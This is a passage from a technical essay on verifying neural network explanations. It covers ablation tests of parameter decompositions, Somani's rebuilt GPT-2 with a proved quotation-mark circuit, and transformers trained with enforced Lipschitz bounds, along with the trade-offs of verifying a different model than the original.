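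Requiring the network to work after any combination of unneeded parts is removed is much stricter than requiring it to work after all of them are removed at once. If two parts cancel each other, removing both does no harm but removing one does. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone, and add one more part to make the total correct. Each set would work perfectly with everything else removed, yet the decomposition would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model computes. Removing only some of the other parts would reveal this, because the remaining sets interfere with one another.

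If the requirement held exactly, explanations of separate inputs could be combined. A network containing the parts needed for one text and the parts needed for another would give the right output on both, because each group would be harmless extra parts for the other text. Explanations made from separately trained replacements aren't designed to have this property.

Random removal tests typical combinations of removed parts, but the worst combination can change the output far more. For example, given "The princess lost", the language model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that raise this probability to 0.895 when everything else is absent, and to 0.969 when random amounts of the other parts are present. When an optimization algorithm chose the amounts, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a larger explanation of 150 parts,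 trained to resist such attacks, the probability under attack was 0.443.

These tests run the altered network from input to output, so they capture errors that accumulate or cancel between layers. They don't prove a bound, because at each position in a text about 9,770 parts are supposedly unneeded, and keeping or removing each one gives more than $10^{2,900}$ combinations, too many to test. Finding a harmful combination shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but failing to find one doesn't rule out that a longer search would. The tests also cover only a sample of texts. Bushnaq and colleagues note a further gap in their explanations of single predictions. These record how strongly the parts influence one another but not the functions that connect them, so nobody could compute the model's output from such an explanation alone.

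### A language model rebuilt for verification

Another option is to replace the operations that make a network hard to analyze. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this with a model the size of GPT-2 small. It replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and gives many tokens an attention weight of exactly zero, and uses a piecewise-linear activation function in the MLPs.

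He then removed all 25 LayerNorm steps. During further training, he gradually replaced each step's division by the current standard deviation with division by a fixed number. What remains is a linear operation that the next weight matrix can absorb, so the possible 316-fold enlargement of errors disappears. Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by only 0.0087, but that is a small part of the total cost:

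| Stage | Loss | Rise from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 3.134 | |
| Sparsemax and new activation function | 3.197 | 0.063 |
| LayerNorm removed | 3.206 | 0.072 |
| Two attention heads replaced by programs | 3.241 | 0.107 |

The programs in the last row are short rules that use the identities and positions of the tokens to determine where a head attends. For any given text, this attention pattern is fixed, so the head becomes a linear operation and there is no query-key product to bound.

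The task was to decide whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. The final circuit has three connections, from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to one program head, and from that head to the scores of the two marks. On 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that the circuit always gives the right mark, that irrelevant changes to the text don't alter its choice, and that each connection is necessary on some prompts.

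He also proved that the choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in every coordinate of the final residual stream. Without LayerNorm this takes one line. If the right mark leads by $m$, and $u$ and $u'$ are the vectors that turn the residual stream into the two scores, the choice is safe against changes of size $\epsilon$ exactly when

$$m > \epsilon \sum_i |u_i - u'_i|.$$

This bound has an effectivity index of 1 because some permitted change reduces the lead by exactly the amount on the right-hand side. The smallest safe radius across the prompts was 0.015. The proofs took 67 seconds in total, using exact arithmetic.

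The limits of the result are severe:

- **It concerns a rebuilt model.** The original model has another way of doing the task. Before any program was installed, removing both heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct.
- **The domain is finite.** Somani evaluates the circuit separately on each prompt, so for the answers themselves the proof has no advantage over running the circuit 1,280 times. He reports a counterexample outside the list.
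- **The proof covers the circuit with the rest of the model set to zero.** The full rebuilt model also gave the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, but that is a measurement.
- **The method has worked on only one task at this scale.** Choosing between two kinds of closing bracket requires the same operation as choosing a quotation mark, namely remembering what was opened and copying its type. The only bracket circuit that got every new test prompt right had 340 connections and used all 144 attention heads.

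The bracket searches also show that a circuit can be perfect on a sample and still make errors on other prompts. Smaller circuits that were perfect on the prompts used to find them got 247 of 256 new prompts right in one round and 255 of 256 in the next. Somani concluded that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify."

### Training with a Lipschitz bound

Somani's proof avoids composing errors by calculating each case exactly. Enforcing a Lipschitz bound during training would make worst-case composition tolerable on every input. If every layer had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the layer recursion would add up the defects without amplifying them. *BlockCert* (2025) includes a computer-checked theorem of this kind for transformers whose blocks have certified replacements. For real models, however, its global bound rests on an assumed Lipschitz property and on errors measured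 on sample prompts.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) built transformers whose design guarantees a Lipschitz bound. They modified the attention and residual connections, removed LayerNorm, and limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. One of their methods reduces any singular value that approaches a chosen maximum and barely changes the smaller ones. It works best with the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the method can always offset the growth they cause.

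For a small image classifier this imposed no loss of accuracy. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 15 matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary one with a bound of 7,619, and it withstood deliberate disturbances better. Transformers fared much worse. These are the results for models with 145 million parameters, tested on predicting the next token of internet text:

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
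| 10 | 21.2% |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.4% |
| None enforced | 39.4% |

A bound of 10 would be useful for an explanation because, if it also held from each layer to the output, defects of 0.01 in each of 12 layers could change the output by at most 1.2. But the model with that bound gets little more than half as many tokens right as the baseline, and the model that matches the baseline has a bound far too large to give a useful guarantee.

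The model can be stable despite its enormous bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues obtained the bound by combining the constants of separate components, and they conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. This training may therefore have reduced the true amplification of errors much more than the bound shows, but the proof still has to compose worst cases, so it has the same problem as before.

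Better attention layers might improve the trade-off. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, describes attention layers that compare tokens by squared distance instead of a dot product. Their Lipschitz constant is finite but grows with the length of the text. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites a recent self-attention layer with a constant of 1. But according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nobody has certified a transformer against disturbances as large as those that convolutional networks can withstand.

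### Whether to verify a different model

A proof about a rebuilt model doesn't explain the original. Somani states that he doesn't claim the original model's attention carries out his program. Extending the guarantee to the original would require bounding the difference between the two models' outputs, which is an accumulated error of the kind that is hard to bound with compact proofs.

The reply is that a developer could deploy the rebuilt model, so the guarantee would apply to the system people use and it wouldn't matter how the original worked. This works if the rebuilt model performs well enough and the guarantee covers something worth guaranteeing. At present it is hard to meet one condition without giving up some of the other. Somani's model predicts text nearly as well as the standard design, but his proof covers one choice between two tokens on a fixed list of prompts, and almost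 all of the model remains unexplained. The transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10 has a guarantee for every input, but few people would choose to use it. A Lipschitz bound also doesn't describe what a model computes, so the model would still need an explanation with small defects at every layer. The interaction penalty for crosscoders involved a similar tradeoff, but it made the explanation less accurate rather than the model.

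How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. A developer who needs a certified component for a narrow job can reasonably build a new one and ignore the old one. Someone investigating why an existing model behaved as it did can use the rebuilt model only as a source of hypotheses to test on the original.
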